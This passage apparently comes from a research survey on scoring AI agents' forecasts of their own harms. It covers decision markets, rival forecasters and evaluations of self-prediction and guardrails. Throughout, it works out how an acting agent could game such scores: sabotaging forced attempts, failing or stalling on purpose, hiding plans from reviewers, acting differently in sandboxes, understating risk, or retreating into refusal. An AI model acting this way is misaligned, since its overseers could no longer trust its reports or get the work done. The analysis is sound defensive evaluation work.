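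Chen and colleagues note that the preferred action's probability can be as close to 1 as the decision maker likes, and that the decision maker can set the probabilities after seeing the forecasts. But every action, even the worst, must keep some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that in machine learning very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. In decision markets, large weights make payments volatile. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that shifts this risk from the market's creator to a third party. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses scores of this kind in simulations where agents with different information learn to choose well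 together. Forecasters cannot carry out the action in either setting.

If the agent carries out the forced attempts itself, the theorem fails, and the weights make sabotage more attractive. Suppose a refuser states a hazard of 1 for a low-hazard attempt and wrecks the task whenever the evaluator forces it to try. Its expected forecast loss on the attempt falls from 0.09 to 0. Wrecking the task loses 4.6 in value compared with a normal attempt, but the evaluator forces an attempt in only 5% of cases, so the average loss is 0.23. The refuser therefore benefits from sabotage once the weight on forecasting exceeds about 2.6. An agent that attempts every task benefits only above a weight of about 51. The evaluator can keep the guarantee by having a separate agent make the forced attempts, as with the common set.

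### Attempts in a sandbox

When real harm is unacceptable, the evaluator can run the attempts in a sandbox, a copy of the environment that keeps the effects of actions inside it. The evaluator can also restore the same starting point and try every action on the menu, instead of choosing one at random. Each forecast then has its own outcome, so the evaluator needs no weights. The evaluator can also repeat the attempts to estimate each hazard.

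But a strictly proper score on sandbox outcomes rewards an honest forecast of what happens in the sandbox. A copied database may reproduce the effects of a faulty command exactly, but a copied mailbox cannot reproduce how a customer reacts to a misleading email. Copies tend to leave out other people, other software running at the same time, and damage that takes weeks to appear. If a real attempt has a hazard of 0.1, and 0.04 of that comes from causes the sandbox leaves out, the agent gets its best expected score by stating 0.06.

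Fifty real attempts are too few to detect that gap, because the standard error of a harm rate near 0.1 would be about 0.04, as large as the gap. The evaluator would need several hundred. It's more practical to use the sandbox for harms it can reproduce and to state which harms the score leaves out.

If the agent makes its own sandbox attempts, it can still work carelessly to make the results match its forecasts. It may also behave differently if it recognises the sandbox. Having a separate agent make the attempts prevents the forecaster from doing either, but the results then again reflect another agent's performance.

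### Shares in the outcome

An overseer who always follows an expert's recommendation, without randomising, can still reward the expert for honestly reporting the recommended action's expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is the only feature of the action's outcome for which a score can strictly reward honesty while making the best recommendation optimal. If the score also rewarded honesty about another feature, such as the probability of one particular harm, the expert would be tempted to recommend a slightly worse action that scores better on that feature.

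They show that every suitable score works like a sale of shares in the principal's project, with a price that rises as the expert buys more. Suppose each share pays the value of the result plus 4, so that it never pays a negative amount, and the price of the next share equals the number already bought. The expert buys until the price reaches the expected payment, so the number of shares reveals the expected value. The expected profit is half the square of that number:

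- A low-hazard attempt pays 4.6 per share on average, for a profit of 10.6.
- The safe action pays 3.96, for a profit of 7.8.
- A high-hazard attempt pays 3, for a profit of 4.5.

The expert therefore recommends attempting low-hazard tasks and declining high-hazard ones.

Chen and Kash earlier proposed a similar score for cases with more than two outcomes, and described it as quasi-strictly proper. But their score uses the forecast only to calculate an expected value, so two forecasts with the same expected value receive the same score. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem implies that the score cannot strictly reward an honest forecast of each outcome's probability.

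The theorem still allows rewards for forecasts of things that the recommendation can't affect, such as evidence that the principal sees before acting. An overseer could have an inspector rate the hazard of each task in advance and reward the agent for forecasting the rating accurately. This would test what the agent knows about the tasks it declines without anyone attempting them, although the test would only be as reliable as the inspector's ratings.

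Oesterheld and Conitzer's result carries over well to an agent that acts, because an adviser whose advice is binding already chooses the action. An agent that holds shares in the project also loses money if it sabotages the task after reporting. With several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against short-selling, which would let an expert profit when the project goes badly. The danger is greater if the expert can make it go badly. Shares remove the incentive to decline an attempt, but they don't test an agent's claims about the attempts it declined. They also work only if every result can be valued, and Hudson warns that some outcomes may change what the principal values or can honestly report.

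### Conditioning and two repairs

Asking for a forecast for each action also solves the problem of self-defeating forecasts. In the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers can ask for one forecast with social distancing and another without it. The answers "few cases" with distancing and "many cases" without it are then both correct, whichever policy they choose. Boeken and colleagues prove that knowing only which variables can influence which is enough to guarantee that a correct forecast exists when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the variables it conditions on, and not otherwise.

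This condition is hard for an acting agent to meet. The probability that "an attempt" causes harm is fixed only if the agent would make the attempt in the same way whatever it had forecast. An agent that states 0.1 may work more carefully than it would have after stating 0.5. A precise description of the action, such as running one named command on one named database, leaves less room for such differences.

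Ordinary scores can fail to favour correct forecasts even when conditioning succeeds. Boeken and colleagues prove that no score of the usual kind, applied to the forecast for the action taken, favours correct forecasts under every possible way of turning forecasts into actions. Their proof uses a decision maker who reacts perversely to forecasts. Suppose one action has a hazard of 0.5 and another has 0.01, and the decision maker takes the safer action only if the forecaster states exactly 0.1 for it. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Falsely stating 0.1 reduces this to 0.0081 + 0.0099 = 0.018, so the score favours a false forecast even for the action taken. The theorem also covers decision makers who give every action some chance of being taken. It does not cover scores with inverse-probability weights, because these use the chance of the action as well as the forecast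 and the outcome.

Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. One rewards the forecaster with the value of the result plus a small proper score on the forecast for the action taken. It assumes that the decision maker takes the action whose forecast implies the highest expected value. The weight on the proper score must be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two actions. The forecaster then never gains by steering the decision towards a worse action, and has a strict incentive to forecast honestly for the action taken. This gives the principal more than Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem allows, because the theorem also covers actions arbitrarily close in value, which this scheme excludes.

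In the running example, the smaller gap is 0.64, between attempting a low-hazard task and taking the safe action. A weight on the Brier score below 0.64 is therefore safe. This bound is cautious, since the agent starts to retreat from low-hazard tasks only at a weight of about 8. But a task with a hazard of 0.25 has a gap of only 0.04. An acting agent can also make small changes to how it attempts a task, such as skipping a useful step whose result is hard to predict. The gaps between these variations can be arbitrarily small, so this repair limits the distortion for an acting agent but can't rule it out.

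The other repair removes the part of the Brier score that depends on how predictable the action is. For an action with forecast p that the agent takes n times, with harm in a share f of them, the loss is

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The last term is the correction for chance that Ferro and Fricker use in their decomposition. If the true hazard is q, the expected loss is (q − p)², so an honest agent expects zero loss whether it makes an attempt or takes the safe action. Forecasting therefore gives it no reason to prefer the safe action, however much weight the developer puts on the forecasting score. No score based on a single outcome can do this, so the formula needs at least two outcomes for each action.

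This loss measures only calibration, so it gives no credit for knowledge. It can penalise knowledge if an evaluator puts tasks with different hazards into one group. Over all 1,000 attempts, the uninformed attempter's forecasts of 0.3 match the group's harm rate, so its loss is zero. The informed attempter's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 each differ from that rate by 0.2, so its loss is about 0.04, the same amount by which it beats the uninformed attempter under the ordinary Brier score. The evaluator must therefore group tasks by hazard, which requires already knowing something about the hazards.

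This second repair does work for an agent that acts, because an honest forecast has an expected loss of zero whatever the agent does. But an agent that has already misstated a hazard can still improve its score by causing enough harm to match its forecast. Neither repair tests forecasts for actions that nobody takes.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

All these results assume that the adviser cares only about the score. Boutilier considers a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent the hall if the forecast chance of rain reaches a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.4 and the forecaster believes the chance is 0.3. Reporting 0.4 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, so even a small benefit from the rental makes the lie worthwhile.

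Boutilier subtracts the forecaster's private benefit from the payment, so that the total behaves like a proper score. This requires the mayor to know the benefit. For a mayor who knows it only roughly, Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the mayor can lose. These limits are tighter for scores that punish small errors more steeply.

An AI agent trained to complete tasks may have a similar stake, since it gains by understating the hazard when it needs permission. But in Boutilier's model, the mayor's choice of where to hold the ceremony doesn't affect the weather, so the mayor can always check the forecast. An overseer who blocks an agent's attempt doesn't find out whether it would have caused harm, and an agent that makes the attempt can change the hazard. Compensation alone doesn't solve either problem.

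### Rival forecasters

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so these differences sum to zero. For each action, the principal considers only the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose two forecasters both know the hazards. On a low-hazard task, one says 0.9 for an attempt and the other honestly says 0.1. The overseer relies on the 0.1 and attempts the task. The liar's expected Brier loss is 0.73 and the honest forecaster's is 0.09, so the liar falls behind by 0.64. If both say 0.9, either can gain 0.64 by switching to the truth. Understating a hazard also fails. A forecaster who says 0.1 for a high-hazard attempt gets the overseer to try it, but expects a loss of 0.41 while an honest rival expects 0.25. Steering the overseer towards an action that is easier to forecast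 gains nothing, because the rival's forecast becomes easier too.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of forecasts where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own), the principal takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The principal does not need to choose at random or assign a numerical value to each outcome. Hudson also proves that any symmetric score with this property must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

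The principal can get strictly honest forecasts for every action by promising to take any action on which the forecasters disagree. In theory, the forecasters then never disagree, and the principal still takes the best action. In practice, a tiny error by one forecaster would lead the principal to take an action for no good reason. It is safer to combine rival forecasters with random choice. The principal can then choose at random only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, and so needn't give catastrophic actions any chance.

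The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things. If one of them mistakenly believes that a high-hazard attempt has a hazard of 0.2, the overseer will attempt it, because the rule relies on the most optimistic forecast. Hudson proves that averaging two forecasts also works when the principal maximises expected value, and averaging would reduce the effect of such errors.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal used the forecasts to choose actions. Training accounted for each forecast's effect on the principal's choice, so the models could learn to manipulate that choice. Models trained on the ordinary score became the most accurate on the actions the principal took. However, their accuracy over all actions rose at first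 and then fell sharply, and the principal's gains levelled off. Under the zero-sum score, accuracy over all actions and the principal's gains both kept rising.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than training in which forecasts could not affect the choice. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and the way the principal combined forecasts. But the rivals were always versions of one model, so they largely met the assumption of equal knowledge.

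That assumption fails when one of the rival forecasters also acts, because it knows its own intentions. Choosing a predictable, safe action no longer helps the agent, since the rival can forecast it just as easily, but surprising the rival does. If the agent secretly plans to wreck a low-hazard task, it forecasts a risk of 1 while the rival forecasts 0.1, and the agent wins by 0.81. Wrecking the task loses 4.6 in value, so the agent gains overall once the weight on forecasting exceeds about 5.7, compared with 51 under the ordinary Brier score. Joint scoring therefore works best if the forecasters don't act, or if the rival can see the agent's full plan before forecasting.

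### Deciding which outcomes to forecast

A risk forecast is useful only if the overseer has defined harm well. An overseer who asks only about deleted databases may miss a payment to the wrong account. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends joint scoring to the choice of outcomes. In the paper's example, a company can keep its old software or deploy a new version.

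| Outcome | Value | Probability if old | Probability if new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the company distinguishes all four outcomes, the old software is worth 7.60 and the new version 7.45. The company can merge the two successes and still make the right choice. If it also merges the two failures and treats them as equally likely, the values become 7.40 and 7.75, and the company wrongly deploys the new version.

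Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get a single agent to leave out only what is irrelevant. The simplest possible description is sometimes the right one, so it must earn the top score, but then the agent can always give that description. They therefore add a second agent, which may split the first agent's categories further. Both agents have a reason to keep the list of categories short, but if a split changes the decision, the second agent gains and the first loses. In equilibrium, the first agent gives the shortest list for which no further split would change the decision.

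In one experiment, a model learned to choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a judge. It revealed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, and the judge still identified over 98.5% of the digits. In another, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, choose between two programs that Sonnet could not see. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests. Strong demands for brevity reduced this to just under 2, but Sonnet then made worse choices. Describing the scoring scheme in the prompt led to fewer tests and better choices than the ordinary prompts. Because the models played only the first turn of the game, this result shows that the description works as an instruction but doesn't show whether the incentives work.

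Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models on the actual rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly in only one. These experiments measure whether a judge gets the right information. None compares a stated probability of harm with the outcome of an action the forecaster took.

An overseer could still use the scheme before an agent acts, by rewarding a reviewer for naming a harm that changes the decision. The overseer then doesn't have to rely on the agent to disclose the risks of its own plan, but the theorem assumes that the agent and the reviewer have the same beliefs about what will happen. If the agent conceals part of its plan, the reviewer can't name the harms that would follow from that part.

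## Measurements of how well language-model agents predict their own failures and harms

In many tests of self-forecasting, language-model agents predict success instead of harm. The agent states how likely it is to complete a task, and one minus that probability is its forecast of failure. The agent can still get a perfect forecast score by giving up and predicting failure. An evaluator who looks only at the forecast scores would mistake this for an improvement.

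### Training an agent to forecast its own success

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) added a reward for accurate forecasts to an agent's training, then measured its forecast accuracy and task success. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, working on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each of up to 30 steps, it chose an action and stated the probability that it would complete the task. During training, it attempted each task six times, and the training rewarded each step for the attempt's final result and for the accuracy of that step's forecast.

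Hathidara tried four versions of the forecast reward, all based on the Brier score. The "balanced" versions give successes and failures equal total weight, and the "dispersion" versions add a small bonus for forecasts that differ from the average for that task. A control agent had the same training without the forecast reward. In the table, skill compares each agent's forecasts with a constant forecast of that agent's success rate.

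| Agent | Successful attempts | Brier score, all steps | Skill, all steps | Brier score, first three steps | Skill, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.250 | −3.7 | 0.229 | −0.43 |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.253 | −4.8 to −3.7 | 0.229 | −0.50 |
| Brier | 19.4% | 0.052 | −0.19 to 0.03 | 0.137 | 0.12 |
| Balanced | 19.7% | 0.054 | −0.23 to 0 | 0.139 | 0.12 |
| Brier, dispersion | 18.9% | 0.044 | 0 to 0.18 | 0.140 | 0.09 |
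| Balanced, dispersion | 20.3% | 0.047 | −0.07 to 0.13 | 0.157 | 0.03 |

After training, calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this drop came from lowering the forecasts. Average confidence was 0.475 before training and between 0.08 and 0.16 afterward, while only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts. Failed attempts last longer, so they supply most of the steps. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, close to the trained agents' scores.

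It is unclear whether the trained agents beat a constant forecast over all steps, because that depends on each agent's success rate and Hathidara gives only a range across agents, 0.046 to 0.057. The best version has a skill of 0.18 if its success rate is at the top of that range and 0 if it is at the bottom. The comparison is clearer for the first three steps. Nearly every attempt includes them, so the success rate there is close to the share of attempts that succeed. All four versions have small positive skill on these steps, which is useful because an overseer can still step in at this stage.

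The success rate barely changed, which is evidence against retreat. In TextWorld, another set of text-based games, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2% when Hathidara trained an agent with the forecast reward.

But the reward gave the agent no reason to fail on purpose. Under the plain Brier version, ignoring small bonuses, an honest attempt with success probability p earns an average of p for the result and 1 − p(1 − p) for the forecast, a total of 1 + p². An agent that fails on purpose and forecasts 0 earns 1. The honest attempt always earns more, although the advantage is only 0.04 when p is 0.2. If the forecast counted twice as much, failing on purpose would earn more on every task with a success probability below one half. The experiment therefore shows that forecast training can leave success intact when the forecast has a weight of 1. Repeating it at weights of 2 and 4 would test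 whether agents fail on purpose when doing so earns more reward.

### What the step number already predicts

Successful attempts end sooner, so the step number alone predicts success fairly well. Hathidara tested this with a baseline that rates success as more likely at earlier steps. Over all steps of the trained agents' attempts, the baseline's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85, while the agents' forecasts reached 0.74 to 0.80. In the first three steps, the baseline fell to 0.50, which is chance. The agents' forecasts reached 0.74 to 0.79 on those steps, up from 0.69 before training.

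Lin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four models with budgets of up to 50 steps. They found that the agents' stated confidence was not consistently a better predictor than the step number, and that pooling forecasts from different points in a run hid overconfidence that appeared only late.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that AUROC combines, telling which tasks the agent will fail and telling which attempts at the same task will fail. In the first three steps, the AUROC between tasks rose from 0.83 before training to 0.85–0.90 after it, although the gain was statistically clear for only one version. The AUROC within tasks showed no clear change, at 0.61 before and 0.59–0.66 after. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so this comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

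The main change after training was that the agents recognised difficult tasks earlier. In a small test, the untrained agent forecast exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks when Hathidara removed the randomness from its output. The trained agents' first forecasts had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. This helps an overseer decide which tasks to assign to the agent, but not when to stop an attempt that is going wrong. In TextWorld, however, the first forecasts also became better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara could not establish whether the forecast reward caused this or the agent had just become more consistent at stating a forecast.

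Neither the between-task nor the within-task AUROC would reveal that an agent was giving up on tasks; only the number of completed tasks would. If an agent always gave up on half of its tasks and predicted those failures, its between-task AUROC would improve. The within-task AUROC would exclude those tasks, because it needs both successes and failures on the same task.

Training on recorded attempts rules out retreat, because the agent's choices can no longer affect the outcomes. Hathidara did this too, and the forecasts' AUROC over all steps rose from about 0.5 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Predictions from step number and output length alone scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed what these two factors could explain, the trained forecasts still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

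On WebShop, a reward based on absolute error gave an AUROC of 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.86 from a reward based on the Brier score. But absolute error encourages an agent to round its predictions towards 0 or 1, and AUROC would not show this rounding.

Forecasts can also become less informative while the agent's behaviour stays much the same. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight in training to attempts whose result the model had predicted wrongly. They measured the share of predicted successes that turned out to be failures. In a multi-turn assistant task, the strongest weighting cut this share from 5.3% to 2.5%, but the model now predicted failure almost every time. Its predictions were right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% without the method and 87.8% at half the extra weight. Average task performance was the same as without the method.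 A measure that counts only predicted successes can therefore improve when the model seldom predicts success.

### Scoring a whole sequence of forecasts

An agent that states a probability at every step produces many forecasts of one outcome. Raghu and colleagues score all of them. With the Brier score, the loss for a run of T steps is

Σ w_t (F_t − Y)²,

where F_t is the forecast at step t, Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the weights w_t add up to 1. The honest forecast at step t is q_t, the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued from that point many times under the same policy. Because the Brier score is strictly proper and every weight is positive, a misstatement at any step raises the expected total.

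Their proof that binned calibration error ignores resolution compares two forecasters much like the two attempters. Half of all tasks succeed with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. A forecaster who states the correct probability for each task has a resolution of 0.09, and one who always says 0.5 has a resolution of 0, but both have a calibration error of zero.

Raghu and colleagues also show that averaging an agent's forecasts before scoring them can reward lying. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at the first step, then rises to 0.7 or falls to 0.3. Honest forecasts average 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the updated chance. Exaggerating the second forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 makes the average match the updated chance and lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.01. Scoring each step separately removes this incentive.

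The guarantee for the full score holds only for a fixed policy, because an agent that chooses actions to improve its score changes q_t. If the agent forecasts honestly, its expected loss is the weighted average of q_t(1 − q_t), which it can reduce to zero by giving up at the first step.

The agent could also improve its score by changing the order of its actions. By default, Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight, so the first forecast in a ten-step task has a weight of 0.18. Suppose one risky action decides the outcome and succeeds half the time. If the agent takes it last, all ten honest forecasts are 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.25. If the agent takes it first, only the first forecast is uncertain and the expected loss is about 0.045. The success rate is the same in both cases, so it would not reveal the change. An overseer who wants checks before an irreversible action would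 need to look at the order of the actions.

Unfinished runs give an agent another way to improve its score without doing better at the tasks. Raghu and colleagues ran 500 WebShop tasks and excluded 192 that ended in malformed output. Of the rest, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. Counting the unfinished runs as failures, rather than leaving them out, lowered the average logarithmic loss from 0.816 to 0.657. They stress that the scoring caused this drop and that the agent did no better at the tasks. Their method assumes that the time limit is unrelated to how a run is going. An agent trained on this score could violate that assumption by stalling until time ran out and forecasting failure. Tracking the share of runs that finish would reveal the stalling.

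### Whether a model's predictions are about itself

A model may predict its own behaviour correctly only because it knows how AI systems usually behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this with nine evaluations of behaviour and ability. Several measure harmful behaviour, such as using a forbidden tool under pressure, lying when instructions encourage it, or breaking a company's policy because a customer insists. Each evaluation covers several conditions, such as different exam subjects or types of request. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

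The study covered six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, with the frontier models tested both with and without reasoning. Some questions were about "you" and others were about capable AI agents in general. The table gives average correlations.

| What the model saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
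| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. The other models' average measured behaviour was an even better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar also showed each model its own record on other conditions, and its predictions then had a correlation of 0.19 with its measured behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same record as an outside analyst.

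A model's answers contained a little information beyond this shared pattern. After controlling for the other models' behaviour, predictions based on the test questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. This may not be self-knowledge, since the correlation could come from reading the questions in a way that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models', although the data could not rule out a modest advantage.

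On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The gap was 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact questions. An overseer who relies on an agent's stated risk should therefore expect it to be too low. Asking about a generic agent removes much of this bias without reducing accuracy.

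Other models' behaviour is a demanding baseline for risk forecasts, but correlation can't detect an agent that always refuses. If a model never does the harmful thing, its harm rate is zero in every condition, so the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar excluded nine combinations of model and evaluation for this reason, including five of the twelve model versions on a test of blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die. They list these cases, and zero harm on such tests may simply be good behaviour. But the same rule would exclude an agent that refuses every task, including useful ones.

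One of the evaluations comes close to measuring retreat. It records how often an airline's customer-service agent hands a conversation to a person, which counts as "no violation" in the matching test of policy breaches. An agent that handed over every conversation would have no violations and a hand-off rate of 100%. The correlation analysis would drop it from both tests because its results never varied, though the raw hand-off rate would still show the retreat. But every customer in these tests asks for something the policy forbids, so the hand-off rate can't show how much legitimate work the agent would give up.

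### When training on self-prediction changes the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four open models to predict their own tendency to answer "yes" to groups of questions, using records of their past answers. This made the models much better at the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But training also changed the measured tendency itself, by 0.27 on average for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B, so a trained model's prediction may partly describe its behaviour before training.

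On an evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. A predictor based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like those models. Subtracting that 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict properties of its next answer, its gain on this evaluation came entirely from becoming more like the other models.

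This result shows that self-prediction scores can rise because behaviour has changed, even when nothing rewards the change. It is not evidence of retreat, because these models had no reward for making themselves predictable and did not move towards refusal. Evaluators can check whether changed behaviour contributed to a higher score by measuring the behaviour again after training and testing whether an outside predictor has improved too.

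### When stated probabilities and actions come apart

An agent can also change how often it acts while its stated probabilities stay almost the same. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 frontier models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The outcomes were close to a coin toss and came after the models' training data ended. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline to answer because the question was unpredictable.

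The models gave an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a panel of technical indicators. Between these two conditions, the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. An overseer watching the probabilities would hardly have noticed that the models were answering about eight times as often.

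In another experiment on 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced every number on the panel with values from a different date. The models answered 36.8% of the time with the false panel, 37.6% with the real one and 24.5% with a shorter display. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the increase over the shorter display, while four models never answered and three almost always did.

In the share-price test, Aggarwal scored the 257 probabilities that the models gave after seeing the full panel. Their Brier score was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for a constant forecast of the base rate, so their skill was −0.12. AUROC was 0.35, which means that higher probabilities tended to go with price falls. But the average forecast was 49.1% and prices rose in 50.6% of cases, so comparing the two averages would not have revealed the problem.

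Most answers stayed close to 50%, so the gap between probabilities and actions is less alarming than it would seem from the 54% rate. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as answers, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Telling a client that the chance is 52% differs little from telling them that nobody can know. The finding would matter more for an agent that placed a trade at the same stated probability.

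Asking for a judgement first also changed what the models did. When Aggarwal told them to classify whether the question was predictable before choosing an action, the answer rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An unrelated instruction of the same length reduced it only to 47.6%. An agent asked to forecast its risk before acting may therefore behave more cautiously than it otherwise would, so an evaluator should also run the same tasks without asking for a forecast.

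Aggarwal included a good check for retreat by adding questions that the models could answer from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. The models declined none of 864 such questions and answered all but one correctly. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines minus the share of answerable questions that it declines, so an agent that always declines scores zero.

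A different measure in the same study failed this test. Aggarwal had set a target of 42 in advance, but an agent could score 50 by declining every question, because 216 of the questions were unanswerable and only 72 were answerable. Scoring such an agent first, as with the refuser, reveals the problem.

In three of the question sets, an agent could get a perfect score even on the better measure by declining every question that contained the word "will", because all the unanswerable questions contained it and none of the answerable ones did. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions, and it could have learned this shortcut. The model stopped answering the share-price questions entirely. On a separate set where the answerable questions also contained "will", it declined only 2 of 72, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the word. But response formats that left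 no room for reasoning led some trained versions to decline answerable questions too, including 45.8% of those about weather in one run.

### Less harm, with less finished work or more hand-offs

Risk forecasts are meant to reduce harm, so developers may judge them by how much harm remains when a system acts on them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated a controller that can allow each action an agent proposes, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person to approve it. Their method, CASEL, weighs the probability that the action will fail, how serious a failure would be and whether it can be undone. They compared it with simpler rules using the same amount of computation.

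Each run in the simulation has 20 actions. It counts as harmful if at least one action with serious consequences fails, and as successful if no action fails.

| What the controller considers | Harmful runs | Successful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every action goes ahead | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Probability of failure | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
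| Probability × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| Consequence alone | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |

Compared with doing nothing, every rule reduces harm and increases success. Among the rules, those with less harm also have fewer successful runs and require more work from people. Replacing the probability rule with CASEL takes about five extra approvals for each harmful run avoided, and replacing CASEL with the probability-times-consequence rule takes about 65. An evaluator who ranked the rules by harm alone would choose the one that relies most on people and has the fewest successful runs.

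Better calibration made only a small difference. Recalibrating the failure probabilities cut calibration error by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues skipped recalibration, the share of harmful runs rose by 1.2 points and the share of successful runs by 0.8 points.

The simulation can't show whether an agent would retreat to safer actions, because it draws proposed actions from a fixed mix, 58% of which only read information. A real agent trained under such a controller might learn to propose more of these. Reading almost never counts as harmful in the simulation, and a run succeeds whenever nothing fails, so an agent that only read could appear both safe and successful. The simulation also assumes that human approval prevents 96% of failures, which may be optimistic for a reviewer with a long queue.

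Tests on real models show a similar trade-off, though not for every model. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a model predicts the consequences of each proposed action, and the system sends risky actions back for revision. The table shows how this changed scores on digital office tasks, in points out of 100.

| Model | Change in safety adherence | Change in task completion |
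|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 |

Gemini became somewhat safer without completing less work, so a safety gain doesn't require avoiding tasks. GLM traded completed work for safety at about the same rate as Terra. An evaluator can't tell how much of that lost work was prudent avoidance without knowing which tasks went unfinished and what they were worth. On simulated household tasks, the same constraint lowered Terra's task success from 97.5% to 94.0% and roughly doubled its rate of unsafe actions, from 6.1% to 12.7%.

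When the models could choose whether to consult the predictions, they often changed their actions without becoming safer. On the office tasks, they changed their action after 88–95% of consultations, but safety improved in at most 20% of the cases checked. Because most actions were harmless, the predictions could also be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, a weakness they shared with Finley's tornado forecasts.

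The study also replaced the predictions with deliberately corrupted ones, and some of the safety gains remained. A fall in harm after an agent starts using risk predictions is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are accurate. Running the same system with corrupted predictions would show how much of the improvement depends on their content and how much comes from interrupting the agent.

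## Evidence from people who forecast results they control

Developers have only recently begun to score language-model agents on forecasts of their own results, but people have worked under similar arrangements for decades. Soviet factory managers announced how much they would produce, company executives forecast profits they later report, and heart surgeons in some US states are judged on the death rates of patients they agreed to operate on. The surgeons don't state probabilities, but the states compare these death rates with a prediction based on how ill the patients were.

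### A bonus for choosing an accurate target

Under an ordinary quota, a manager earns a bonus for beating the target, and so has a reason to persuade the planners that the factory can't produce much. A Soviet reform of 1971 let managers revise the planners' tentative target and paid them more for choosing a higher one. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed the formula. The planners offer a bonus B₀ for a tentative target T₀, the manager announces a target t, and the factory then produces y:

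- planned bonus = B₀ + β(t − T₀)
- if y is at least t, actual bonus = planned bonus + α(y − t)
- if y is below t, actual bonus = planned bonus − γ(t − y).

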